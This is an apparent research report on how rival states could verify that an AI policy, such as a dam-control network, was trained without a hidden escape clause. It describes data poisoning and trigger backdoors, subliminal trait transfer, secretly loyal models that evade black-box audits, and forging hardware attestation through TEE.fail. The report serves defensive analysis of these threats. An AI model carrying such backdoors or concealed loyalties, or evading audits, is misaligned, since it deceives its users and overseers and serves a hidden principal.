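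This is stronger than an ordinary coin flip, because the ministry never learns the seed and so can't arrange its data to suit it.

Joint training also hides the intermediate weights, so no party can steer the run by reacting to them. For example, a party can't use the data-ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues, or stop training when the network happens to suit it.

The drawback is that honest engineers can't see when training is going wrong. The parties would have to program rules in advance for restarting training and changing the step size, or let the protocol reveal a few agreed figures, such as the average error.

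Joint training protocols should reveal very little. Xie and colleagues studied earlier protocols in which the data's owner sees some intermediate results but never the *adapter*, the small set of added weights that the model's owner is training. Using the values inside the network for a single batch of 32 texts, the data owner could build a copy of the adapter that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test texts. A copy built from only the network's output scores matched the original on about 94%.

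The protocol in *SecP-Tuning* is unsuitable for commitments, for a similar reason. To save time, it gives the network's outputs to the data owner, who calculates the error and chooses the next update on an ordinary computer. A committer who was also the data owner would therefore choose every update.

Cheating is still possible in two ways at the end of the run. The side that sees the finished network first could refuse to release its own shares if it dislikes the result, a problem Cleve proved unavoidable for coin flips. The penalties and the rule allowing only one registered run would help here too. Once the committer has the weights, it can also search them for input changes that exploit the network, even if it was trained honestly, as Eggen and colleagues describe.

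The states could prevent that search by keeping the weights secret and computing each decision jointly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, running a batch of 32 short texts through the eight layers that used secret values took about 44 seconds on a fast link. That would be quick enough for a dam that adjusts its releases a few times a day. But either state could then disable the policy by disconnecting its computer, so the agreement would have to specify what the dam does in that case.

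### A party that breaks the rules

Most MPC systems for machine learning are secure only against *semi-honest* parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. That assumption may be reasonable for two hospitals pooling their records, but a committer planting an escape clause would depart from the protocol. The counterparty therefore needs *malicious security*, which protects it even if the other party departs from the protocol in arbitrary ways.

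Cheating in a semi-honest protocol can be very easy. Suppose a weight is 42 and the two sides hold the shares 77 and 65. If the ministry adds 5 to its share, the weight becomes 47, and the engineers have no way to notice. The ministry can't see the weight, but it may not need to. If the states are fine-tuning a public model, the ministry could work out in advance which change would plant a clause, then add that change to its shares just before training ends.

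Maliciously secure protocols prevent this by attaching a tag to every shared number. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version in which the tag is the number multiplied by a secret key. The parties hold shares of the number, the tag and the key. If the key is 37, the tag for 42 is 1,554. To avoid detection, a ministry that adds 5 to the number must also add 5 × 37 = 185 to the tag, but it doesn't know the key. Real keys are long enough to make a lucky guess extremely unlikely. If the tag doesn't match, the honest party stops before the protocol reveals anything.

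Tags protect numbers only after they enter the protocol. Wang and colleagues' system, designed for data sales, also checks that the seller uses the same dataset throughout. A similar check against a published fingerprint would stop the ministry from swapping datasets at the last moment, but not from poisoning the data before publishing the fingerprint.

These protections require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues consider general-purpose protection against malicious participants too slow for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their own system withstands malicious participants, but it estimates how much a dataset would improve a model rather than running the full training. It takes about two hours to assess one batch of data for a large transformer and relies on a dealer who follows the protocol.

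### How far joint training has come

SecureML (2017) trained linear models and small neural networks across two servers and introduced a fast method for rounding products, which many later systems still use. CrypTen, from Facebook's AI researchers, let programmers write secure training code much like ordinary PyTorch code. Falcon trained larger image classifiers with three parties and could detect cheating if at least two were honest. Piranha moved the calculations onto graphics chips. Xie and colleagues point out that these frameworks mostly train image classifiers from scratch and can't fine-tune a language model without further work, because some of the values are too large or too small for their number formats.

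*SecP-Tuning* reports that updating every weight in RoBERTa-large takes about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of communication per training step. These figures seem inconsistent, because sending 970 gigabytes over the 3-gigabit-per-second link should take at least 20 minutes, even with traffic flowing in both directions at once. By either figure, a run of a thousand steps would take at least a week and close to a petabyte of traffic, for a model with only about 355 million weights.

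With VeilTune (November 2026), fine-tuning a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative took 2.5 hours, compared with 65.9 hours for full fine-tuning in MPC. Xie and colleagues report this as a 26-fold speedup, but much of the gain comes from training less of the model. VeilTune trains an adapter of about 131,000 weights in the last eight layers and treats the rest of the model as public. Multiplying by a public weight needs no messages between the parties, so this saving would disappear if the whole network were secret. The two times were also measured on different hardware, because the 65.9-hour figure comes from the SecP-Tuning paper.

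The table shows the resources used by complete runs with 16 training examples per category. The fast link resembles a local network, and the slow one resembles a long-distance connection, which is probably more realistic for two states.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Fast link | Slow link | Communication per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17 | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB |
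| News topics | 56 | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 68 | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Business reviews | 100 | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | 20.5 TB |

Each run had 150 steps, except the sentence task, which had 100. The totals exclude creating the triples, which adds about a quarter to the communication. Accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

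Part of that loss comes from the fast rounding method inherited from SecureML. It occasionally produces an enormous error, and each training step involves millions of roundings. VeilTune checks each step for implausibly large slopes and secretly skips any step that has one. It skipped about 10% of the steps for film reviews and half of those for business reviews.

This works well for its purpose but causes two problems for a commitment. The failures depend on the random shares, so a second run with the same seed and data could skip different steps and produce a different network. The states couldn't check the result simply by repeating the run. A cheating committer could also deliberately corrupt its shares to make the protocol skip steps it wanted to avoid, such as those using the counterparty's data.

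VeilTune doesn't claim to prevent such cheating. It assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that a trusted dealer supplies the triples without colluding with either party. In the multiplication example, a dealer who knows that *a* is 15 and hears the parties announce a difference of 9 can work out that *x* is 6. A dealer who supplied a false *c* could change the product. A neutral state could be the dealer, but both sides would have to trust it completely. VeilTune therefore doesn't yet offer what the two river states need, and neither does any other system described here for training language models.

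### How sealed hardware vouches for a training run

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) offers much of the same privacy with far less overhead. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the owner's operating system. The chip encrypts the data in the TEE's memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. The states could load an agreed training program into a TEE and give it their data in encrypted form. In principle, even the machine's owner couldn't read the weights or change them during training.

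The counterparty learns what ran inside the TEE through *attestation*, a signed report from the hardware. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests to the training of language models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It works roughly as follows.

1. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads it into the TEE.
2. The graphics chip starts up only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. It sets up an encrypted connection to the processor and provides a signed report of its own configuration.
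3. Someone requests a training run and includes a fresh random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The program trains the network and takes fingerprints of the architecture, settings, data and finished weights.
5. The processor combines all of these fingerprints, and a key that Intel has certified signs the result.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of the agreed program and data.

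If the dataset is too large for the protected memory, the owner could alter it on disk during the run. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore fingerprint each example, together with its position in the file, whenever the program reads it. They combine the fingerprints so that the result is the same whatever order the program reads the examples in. This suits ordinary training, which shuffles its data, but the combined fingerprint doesn't show which order the program used. For a commitment, the agreed program should therefore take the order from the joint seed.

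The fingerprints and reports added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, but preparing a dataset directly from disk took about 60% longer. These figures don't include the overhead of the TEE itself. The team tested full training only on the small GPT-2 model.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that a trusted execution environment (TEE) reduced throughput by 4–8% for language models answering questions on a single H100. Training on several chips adds more overhead because the hardware has to encrypt the traffic between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested training on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with and without TEE protection.

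| Model | Number format | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights | bfloat16 | 13% |
| 41 billion weights | 8-bit | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some active at a time | As tuned by the team | 11% |

The calculations themselves ran at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology, though the two runs in each pair differed only in their protection settings. They didn't measure training across several servers, where the overhead could be considerably higher because protected chips have to exchange data with the network hardware through the processor rather than directly.

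A 13% overhead is far smaller than that of MPC or zero-knowledge proofs, and would be acceptable for almost any commitment. But the attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it.

### When the committer owns the machine

Companies mostly use TEEs to protect their data from a cloud provider's software and staff, and they usually assume that the provider won't take its own servers apart. But a committer that trains the policy in its own data centre can take the servers apart in private, for as long as it likes.

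In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published an attack called *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They placed a home-made device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same location in the same way, so patterns in the traffic revealed secret keys. These included an Intel attestation key from a machine whose security status was fully up to date.

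With that key, the researchers could sign reports for software that had never run in a TEE. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running programs on an unprotected graphics chip. AMD's latest server processors were vulnerable to a related attack. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had already published Wiretap, a similar attack on Intel servers with an older type of memory, and a separate group had published another, Battering RAM.

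A ministry with such a key could easily fake a commitment. It could train a network with an escape clause on ordinary computers, then sign a false report that the agreed program had produced it. The counterparty would see a valid signature and matching fingerprints. Unlike a forged training log, the report would contain no intermediate steps for anyone to check by repeating them.

The manufacturers have not promised a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

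Nvidia's published promises are harder to reconcile with the attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper from two months earlier, lists protection against devices that intercept memory traffic as a design goal, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Nvidia also says on a product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, that data stays protected "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". In practice, Nvidia's protection depends on an Intel or AMD processor, and those companies don't claim that their processors can withstand an owner with physical access.

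Systems with several chips have other gaps. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, traffic between the graphics chips isn't encrypted. Blackwell chips such as the B200 do encrypt it, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that attestation on Blackwell doesn't yet cover the software that manages the connections between chips. Outsiders also find it hard to check Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct it from incomplete documents because only one component of the software was open source.

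Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that users of TEEs have begun to adopt. Users can require evidence that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places. Two rival states would need a place that neither could enter alone, such as the jointly guarded facility that Cankaya proposes, and would then be relying on guards and cameras as much as on the chip.

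Another option is to run the same training in two TEEs, one in each country, and compare the results. If at least one TEE was intact, a forged result from the other would show up as a mismatch. However, both TEEs would hold the data, so privacy would require both to be intact. A state that broke into its own TEE could read the other state's secrets.

### Chips that both sides can inspect

Guards can keep people away from a chip, but they can't show that its manufacturer was honest. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and a rival of the United States might fear that they had built in a weakness or would sign false reports if their government asked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to trust a chip when its designer, manufacturer and owner might all work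 together against the verifier.

They expect the security features of current and upcoming AI chips to be inadequate. Small teams with low budgets have repeatedly defeated such features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's TEEs and related components. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security.

To check a chip physically, inspectors would remove its layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. They would compare the circuits with the published design and search that design for hidden functions. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security components, or examining different layers at the same time on several copies of the chip. They consider this feasible but slow and expensive.

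The scan destroys the chip, so nobody can scan the one that will do the training. Instead, the committer could supply, for example, 20 chips of the same design, and the two states could choose one at random for the training and scan the other 19. If the committer has tampered with one chip, there is a 5% chance that it will be chosen for the training and escape the scan. If the committer has tampered with two or more, at least one will be scanned. This assumes that a scan always reveals tampering. Random selection also doesn't help if the agreed design contains a flaw that only one side knows about.

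If the two sides designed chips jointly, engineers from both could examine the plans before production. Baker and colleagues call for open designs for the security components, which leading experts would test before they are built into AI chips. The two sides would also have to agree on who controls the keys that approve new firmware, since a manufacturer that kept them could change a chip's behaviour after inspection. For large-scale AI, adopting these designs could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

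The states could put the trusted functions in separate devices and leave the AI chips unmodified. Proposals called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place devices vetted by both sides next to the AI chips to record the data passing between the chips and check it against the declared work. Such devices can be simpler and slower than an AI chip, which makes them easier to secure, and some versions could be added to existing hardware. But they monitor the chips only from the outside, and Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program.

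None of this has a firm timetable. Baker and colleagues recommend development and pilot projects, then attempts by world-class experts to break the results, then manufacture, but they give no dates for these stages. They suggest that states rely at first on methods that are closer to ready, such as whistleblower programmes. Funding has been small for a hardware programme. They cite $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, and an announcement in 2025 of a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in general.

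The states could probably train a small policy on inspected hardware much sooner. A network that controls a few dams doesn't need the fastest chips, so they could train it on an older, simpler processor with larger features and far fewer circuits to check. They could also scan most of the batch.

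## Honest training on inputs that one party has corrupted

Suppose the two states flip coins for the seed, train the network on inspected hardware and repeat every step without finding a mismatch. The ministry could still get its escape clause by putting it into the inputs beforehand. A few hundred of its historical records might pair a peculiar pattern of gauge readings with a release that is too small. The network would learn that pairing, and every check on the run would pass because the training took place as declared. The architecture, scoring rule or code could carry a clause in the same way.

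Goldwasser and colleagues call cases like this, in which the trainer also supplies the expertise, "considerably harder to handle". But they think poisoned data would probably not meet the strict standard of undetectability that their own backdoors meet, because known statistical tests can detect traces of it. A committer who loses control of the random numbers may therefore have to resort to a method that leaves evidence.

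### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

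At every model size, 250 corrupted documents were enough, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text didn't protect them.

The team got similar results with other behaviours. They trained one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests followed by a phrase that was similar but not identical to the trigger, so a counterparty is unlikely to set off such a clause by accident.

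These are all simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test complicated ones. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The largest AI models train on trillions of tokens, so applying the figure of 250 to them is an extrapolation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone who opened one of those poisoned documents would notice the gibberish. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a subtler effect, called *subliminal learning*. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the effect and tests it further. A "teacher" model that prefers some animal writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the animal and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then tends to prefer the same animal.

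Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and it answers number puzzles with 2*w* and sets water releases at 3*w*. The teacher and student both start with *w* = 1. Training the teacher to release more water moves its weight to 1.2, so its answer to the puzzles becomes 2.4. A student that learns to answer 2.4 must also move its weight to 1.2, which raises its water release from 3 to 3.6, although its training data included nothing about water. A real network has too many weights for such an exact match, but under certain conditions each training step still moves the student roughly towards the teacher.

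This makes a public starting seed dangerous if it is known before the training data is fixed. A ministry that knew the seed could compute the starting weights, use them to build a teacher model containing the clause, and have that model generate harmless-looking data. Fixing the data before the coin flip prevents this. That precaution doesn't help if the states fine-tune an existing public model, because everyone already has the starting weights. In that case the committer should not be able to generate or select any of the data.

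Researchers disagree about whether different starting weights block the effect completely. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires teacher and student to share starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small language models, by changing one factor at a time. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison model did, and the median rise in its probability of naming the animal in those cases.

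| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every comparison model | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is much weaker without shared starting weights, but it occurs far more often than chance would explain, and one student without them still gained 61 points. A committer who doesn't know the student's weights can't search in advance for data that happens to work on that student, so making the committer fix the data before learning the weights still removes most of the advantage. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the students' language ability.

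The traits in these tests were mostly fondness for particular animals, which is very different from an escape clause, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites other work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in the same way. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that some poisoned data gets past even inspectors who know what to look for, and that the attack works across model families. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, so a few hundred such documents in a very large dataset should have little effect.

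### From triggers to loyalties

A fixed response to a fixed trigger might be enough for a dam, but a state that makes commitments through a negotiating agent might want a more flexible clause that has the agent quietly favour that state whenever it can. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a *secret loyalty*, meaning that a model advances the interests of a particular actor, the *principal*, without its users or auditors knowing. When IAPS wrote its report, it considered trigger phrases already feasible but thought models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. It expected that to change soon.

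Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version. They fine-tuned three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. Each model did so in about 70% of new conversations with such users. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% when the user's views favoured a different politician.

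Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing with any of five questioning techniques, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Auditors who knew the name succeeded in 0 to 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and model. A counterparty would have this advantage, since the committer is the obvious principal. At 17% per attempt, an auditor would probably succeed within 20 attempts. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, the success rate fell to 3% or less. And no amount of questioning is likely to find a trigger that contains a secret number.

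The loyalty also needed much more data than a simple trigger did. Its training set contained about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the model when not to act. A backdoor that responded to one fixed sentence with another worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. If this pattern holds, a committer who wants a flexible clause has to hide more evidence. It may not hold, because a capable model already knows what most governments want and might need only a few examples to learn when to act on that knowledge.

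None of this yet amounts to an agent that pursues a hidden goal by its own judgement. Lamerton and Roger's models gave one kind of bad advice in one kind of conversation, and did so less reliably when an automated auditor led the conversation. ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers small models that act on their loyalties whenever a relevant topic comes up, but they only favour a soft drink or a film. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty is dangerous only if the model learns the loyalty its trainer intended, conceals it, and is capable and well placed enough to act on it. So far, researchers have mainly shown that models can learn an intended loyalty and conceal it from auditors who can only ask questions.

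### What joint approval of the data can catch

The natural remedy is for both parties to approve the data, which could work well for a small policy. Thirty years of hourly readings make about 263,000 records, which the engineers can compare with their own measurements of the river. The states can also calculate the correct release for each record from the formula in their agreement, so that the ministry doesn't supply any of the answers. They would then immediately see any record with the wrong release.

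A dataset of trillions of tokens is much harder to approve, because a party that reads only a sample can easily miss a small number of poisoned documents. Suppose a dataset has 10 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, and 250 of the documents are poisoned. If the counterparty reads a random million documents, it has a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, it must read 120 million. At one document a minute, that would take a thousand people a year of full-time work.

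An AI system could read everything, but it would also flag some clean documents. If it flagged one in a thousand, the 250 poisoned documents would be mixed in with 10 million clean ones. The parties could delete everything flagged without investigating it and lose only 0.1% of the data. The filter wouldn't have to catch every poisoned document either. If Souly and colleagues' figures apply, removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few in their experiments. But a committer who expects a filter can plant more documents, or documents that the filter won't recognise.

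Lamerton and Roger tested such a reader on their own data by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 random conversations from each of several mixtures for concern on a scale of 1 to 5. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When the share was about 3%, one of the three top-rated conversations was. That is good enough to start an investigation, but these conversations openly encouraged violence, while a false river reading contains nothing alarming.

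*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method, SALVE, for looking for traits in a dataset that no reader could see. When a model instructed to love cats writes number sequences, a copy of that model with the same instructions can predict them slightly more easily. SALVE therefore searches for the instructions that make a dataset most predictable. It first adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the instructions, then asks the model to put them into words, and builds up the text sentence by sentence from the wordings that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 attempts on such number sequences, the resulting text named the right animal, without first training a student model on the data.

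SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal values instead of instructing it. The researchers also looked only for traits that affect a model's behaviour all the time. A few hundred documents among billions would hardly change how predictable the whole dataset is, so SALVE would probably miss a rare trigger of the kind Souly and colleagues planted.

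Each party could have the right to remove data it distrusts without giving reasons. This protects against suspicious documents, but a party could also use it to plant a hidden behavior in the model. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 pairs of answers from an existing dataset and kept the 25,000 that best matched a hidden instruction, such as to flatter the user. All five models trained on this selection moved in the intended direction, although the pairs had no obvious connection with the instruction. A party with an unlimited right to remove data could do the same without adding any data of its own.

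The agreement should therefore cap the number of deletions. Hu and colleagues discarded more than 96% of the pairs. A party that may remove only 0.1% has far less room to shape the data, though how much a small cut could achieve is an open question. Both sides should commit to hashes of their deletions before the coin flip, so that neither can respond to the other's choices or to the seed.

Deleting single items may also leave a hidden signal intact. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random one, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in three Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in four OLMo models. In such cases the signal is partly in the statistics of the whole dataset. The two states can remove some of the places where a signal could be hidden by rounding the readings and calculating the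 releases themselves, but there is no equally simple remedy for text.

**Using old data.** The parties could train only on archives whose fingerprints were public before the negotiations began. The committer then can't write data for this agreement unless it planned far ahead. A state might have done so, since Souly and colleagues point out that attackers can easily alter text on the public web. The parties must also fix the rule for selecting documents, because a free choice among old documents allows the same kind of selection attack as unlimited deletions.

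The parties could use the joint seed to select training documents at random from the archive. If they train on a tenth of it, only about 25 of 250 planted documents will be included, so the committer would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 into the training set. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and it requires an archive much larger than the training run needs.

### Standard designs and shared graders

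The other inputs are easier to settle than the data because they are much smaller. If the states adopt a published architecture that predates their agreement, the ministry has no opportunity to add a component that checks for a secret signature. The states can choose the training code and settings the same way, and each side can build the program from the same source code with its own tools. A committer that wants to change the standard design should have to explain why, and the counterparty should be free to refuse.

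A standard design may perform worse than one the committer's best engineers would have chosen, and a leading AI company would be reluctant to give up its own methods or show them to a rival. If the states start from an existing public model, they also have to trust its makers, though they could choose a model whose makers have no interest in the river.

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores the model's answers needs as much attention as the data. The grader is often a neural network itself, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that attacked this kind of training by poisoning the human judgements used to train the grader. If the promise is precise, the parties can avoid a learned grader. They could train the dam policy in a simulated river and score it with a formula that subtracts points for every cubic metre a release is above or below the agreed share.

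For promises that need judgement, each party could supply its own grader, and the training could use the lower of the two scores. Suppose a policy holds water back in response to the ministry's trigger. The ministry's grader gives this 9 out of 10, but the engineers' grader, which only compares the release with the agreed share, gives it 2. The policy gets 2, so training doesn't reinforce the behaviour. A clause would then have to score well with both graders or concern something that neither measures. But a grader could also mark down every decision that doesn't favour its owner, so the parties should agree on the scoring criteria and test both graders on sample decisions before training starts.

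Another safeguard, suggested in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is to have models from different companies check each other's work, because a single actor is unlikely to have corrupted them all. The two states could each train a network on their own data to apply the same rule. If the networks disagreed about a release by more than a set margin, the dam would follow a fixed schedule until engineers from both states had investigated. The ministry's trigger would then alert the engineers. This works only if two honestly trained networks would normally agree, which is likely for a formula for water releases but much less likely for a negotiation.

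### From the verified weights to the working dam

Even if both states are satisfied with the network, the ministry could install a different one, or install the right one and change it later. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor needed fewer than 900 examples, so brief fine-tuning would be enough to add an escape clause. The agreement should treat every update as a new training run, with the same checks as the first.

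Converting a network's weights to a less precise number format reduces the computing resources it needs, but can also change its decisions. Suppose a network holds water back unless the sum of two weights exceeds 0.05. Weights of 0.449 and −0.351 sum to 0.098, so the network releases the water. Rounded to one decimal place, the weights become 0.4 and −0.4, which sum to 0, so the network holds the water back. A committer who could choose the original weights might arrange for a clause to appear only after rounding. The parties can prevent this by making the conversion the last step of the declared training, so that the final fingerprint and all tests apply to the version that will run.

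The software around the network can also contain an escape clause. Programs prepare the gauge readings before the network receives them and turn its answer into a position for the gates, and either step could include an exception. A policy based on a language model also has standing instructions, which can affect its behaviour as much as training can, so a committer who can edit them doesn't need a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' tests, four short sentences raised the rate at which a model named a particular animal as its favourite from 4% to 98%.

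A counterparty therefore has to tie the whole working system to what it verified. For the dam, this could work as follows.

1. The agreement contains a single fingerprint that covers the final weights, the number format, the software before and after the network, and any standing instructions.
2. Each state runs its own copy of this package on its own computer at the dam. Both computers check the fingerprint every time they start.
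3. Gauges that both sides have inspected sign their readings and send them to both computers.
4. The gates move only when the two computers send the same command. The package uses arithmetic that gives identical results on both machines, so honest copies never disagree.
5. Both computers record every reading and command in a log that neither side can alter unnoticed, and the engineers compare the log with the flow they measure downstream.

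With this arrangement, the ministry gains nothing by substituting another network, because a different command from its computer would not move the gates. The signed readings matter just as much, because a ministry that could report false water levels could get the release it wanted even from an honestly trained network.

The arrangement works only if the engineers have a copy of the weights. If the committer keeps them secret, each decision needs a zero-knowledge proof or a signed report from sealed hardware. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, the parties could check a random sample chosen afterward, but the sample might miss a single decisive act.

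Either state could still disconnect its computer, and whatever the dam does after that is in effect an openly written escape clause. So is the manual override that any dam needs in case of a flood. The states have to agree in advance on a default release that neither would prefer to the network's decisions. They also have to agree on who may use the override, for how long, and how much water a state that uses it owes the other afterwards.

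## What verification would cost on a frontier training run

The two river states could afford almost any of these schemes for a small dam network, but binding themselves through a negotiating agent built on a leading language model would mean verifying a training run that costs around $100 million. Peigné and colleagues published a plan for verifying such a run in June 2026. Their test case is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody has built the proposed system, so most of its cost figures are estimates.

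### How the proposed system would work

Before training, the trainer publishes a single fingerprint that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a *training specification*. The specification lists every operation in one training step, including the matrix sizes, the number formats, the order in which chips add their results, and the seed for shuffling the data. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.

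This first proof doesn't show where the initial weights came from, so a committer could plant a secret vector in them. The plan also hides the specification from the auditor. That suits a company guarding its methods, but a counterparty needs to read the specification to judge whether the training procedure is harmless. Publishing the specification and using a joint seed would solve both problems, because the counterparty could then read the specification and generate the initial weights itself.

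During the run, the trainer's chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in each of the 126 layers at every step and link the fingerprints in a chain.

A dishonest trainer could publish a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor attaches its own device to the cables between servers and fingerprints the traffic. The trainer must later show that the values it recorded match those that crossed the cables. Extra training steps would also appear as extra traffic. No open design exists yet for a device that can hash 400 gigabits per second, and engineers still have to work out which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in the neural network.

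Once the record is final, the auditor reveals a random seed it fixed before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer has to prove. For each challenge, the trainer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation on ordinary chips and passes the results to a proof program. The program checks these results against the fingerprints and proves that a random sample is correct.

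Existing provers convert a network to whole numbers, but this one would prove the chip's own floating-point arithmetic, so the proof would apply to the network the chips trained rather than to a converted copy. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and multiplies 1.25 × 10² by 2.03 × 10¹. The prover shows that 125 × 203 is 25,375, that this rounds to 254 in three digits, and that the exponents add up to 3. This gives 2.54 × 10³, exactly what the chip calculated.

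Rounding rules out the fast sumcheck method, which assumes that sums come out the same in any order. The prover instead has to go through each sum one multiplication at a time. Doing this for every entry in a matrix product would take too much computation, so the prover checks 4,605 entries chosen at random.

### The estimated bill

| Component | Cost on a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
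| Making the calculations exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Fingerprinting intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate for an optimised program; a simpler method added 1.6–3.3% |
| Proofs for challenged steps | $0.33 million | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |
| Total | $2–10 million (2–10%) | |

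One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping every copy from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping every copy from a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. These figures leave out the optimiser's running averages, which could need another four times as much space. A trainer that deletes old weights must either answer challenges before each deletion or keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them.

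Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would cost about $14,000, or seven hours on 1,024 chips, which may be too low because they assume that the step processes only 2,048 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations processes about 16 trillion tokens, or 160 million per step if it has 100,000 steps. The slope for each weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving even a sample of the slopes would cost far more than $14,000 unless the proof also sampled the tokens.

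Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The riskiest step is proving the backward pass in the chip's own number format. They knew of nobody who had done this for a full language model, and their first target is a model with one million weights. If they found a fundamental obstacle at this step, they would have to redesign the system.

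### Why the estimate fell from $50 trillion

Peigné and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the cost of computation by about 500,000. At that rate, verifying a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion, more than the annual GDP of the United States.

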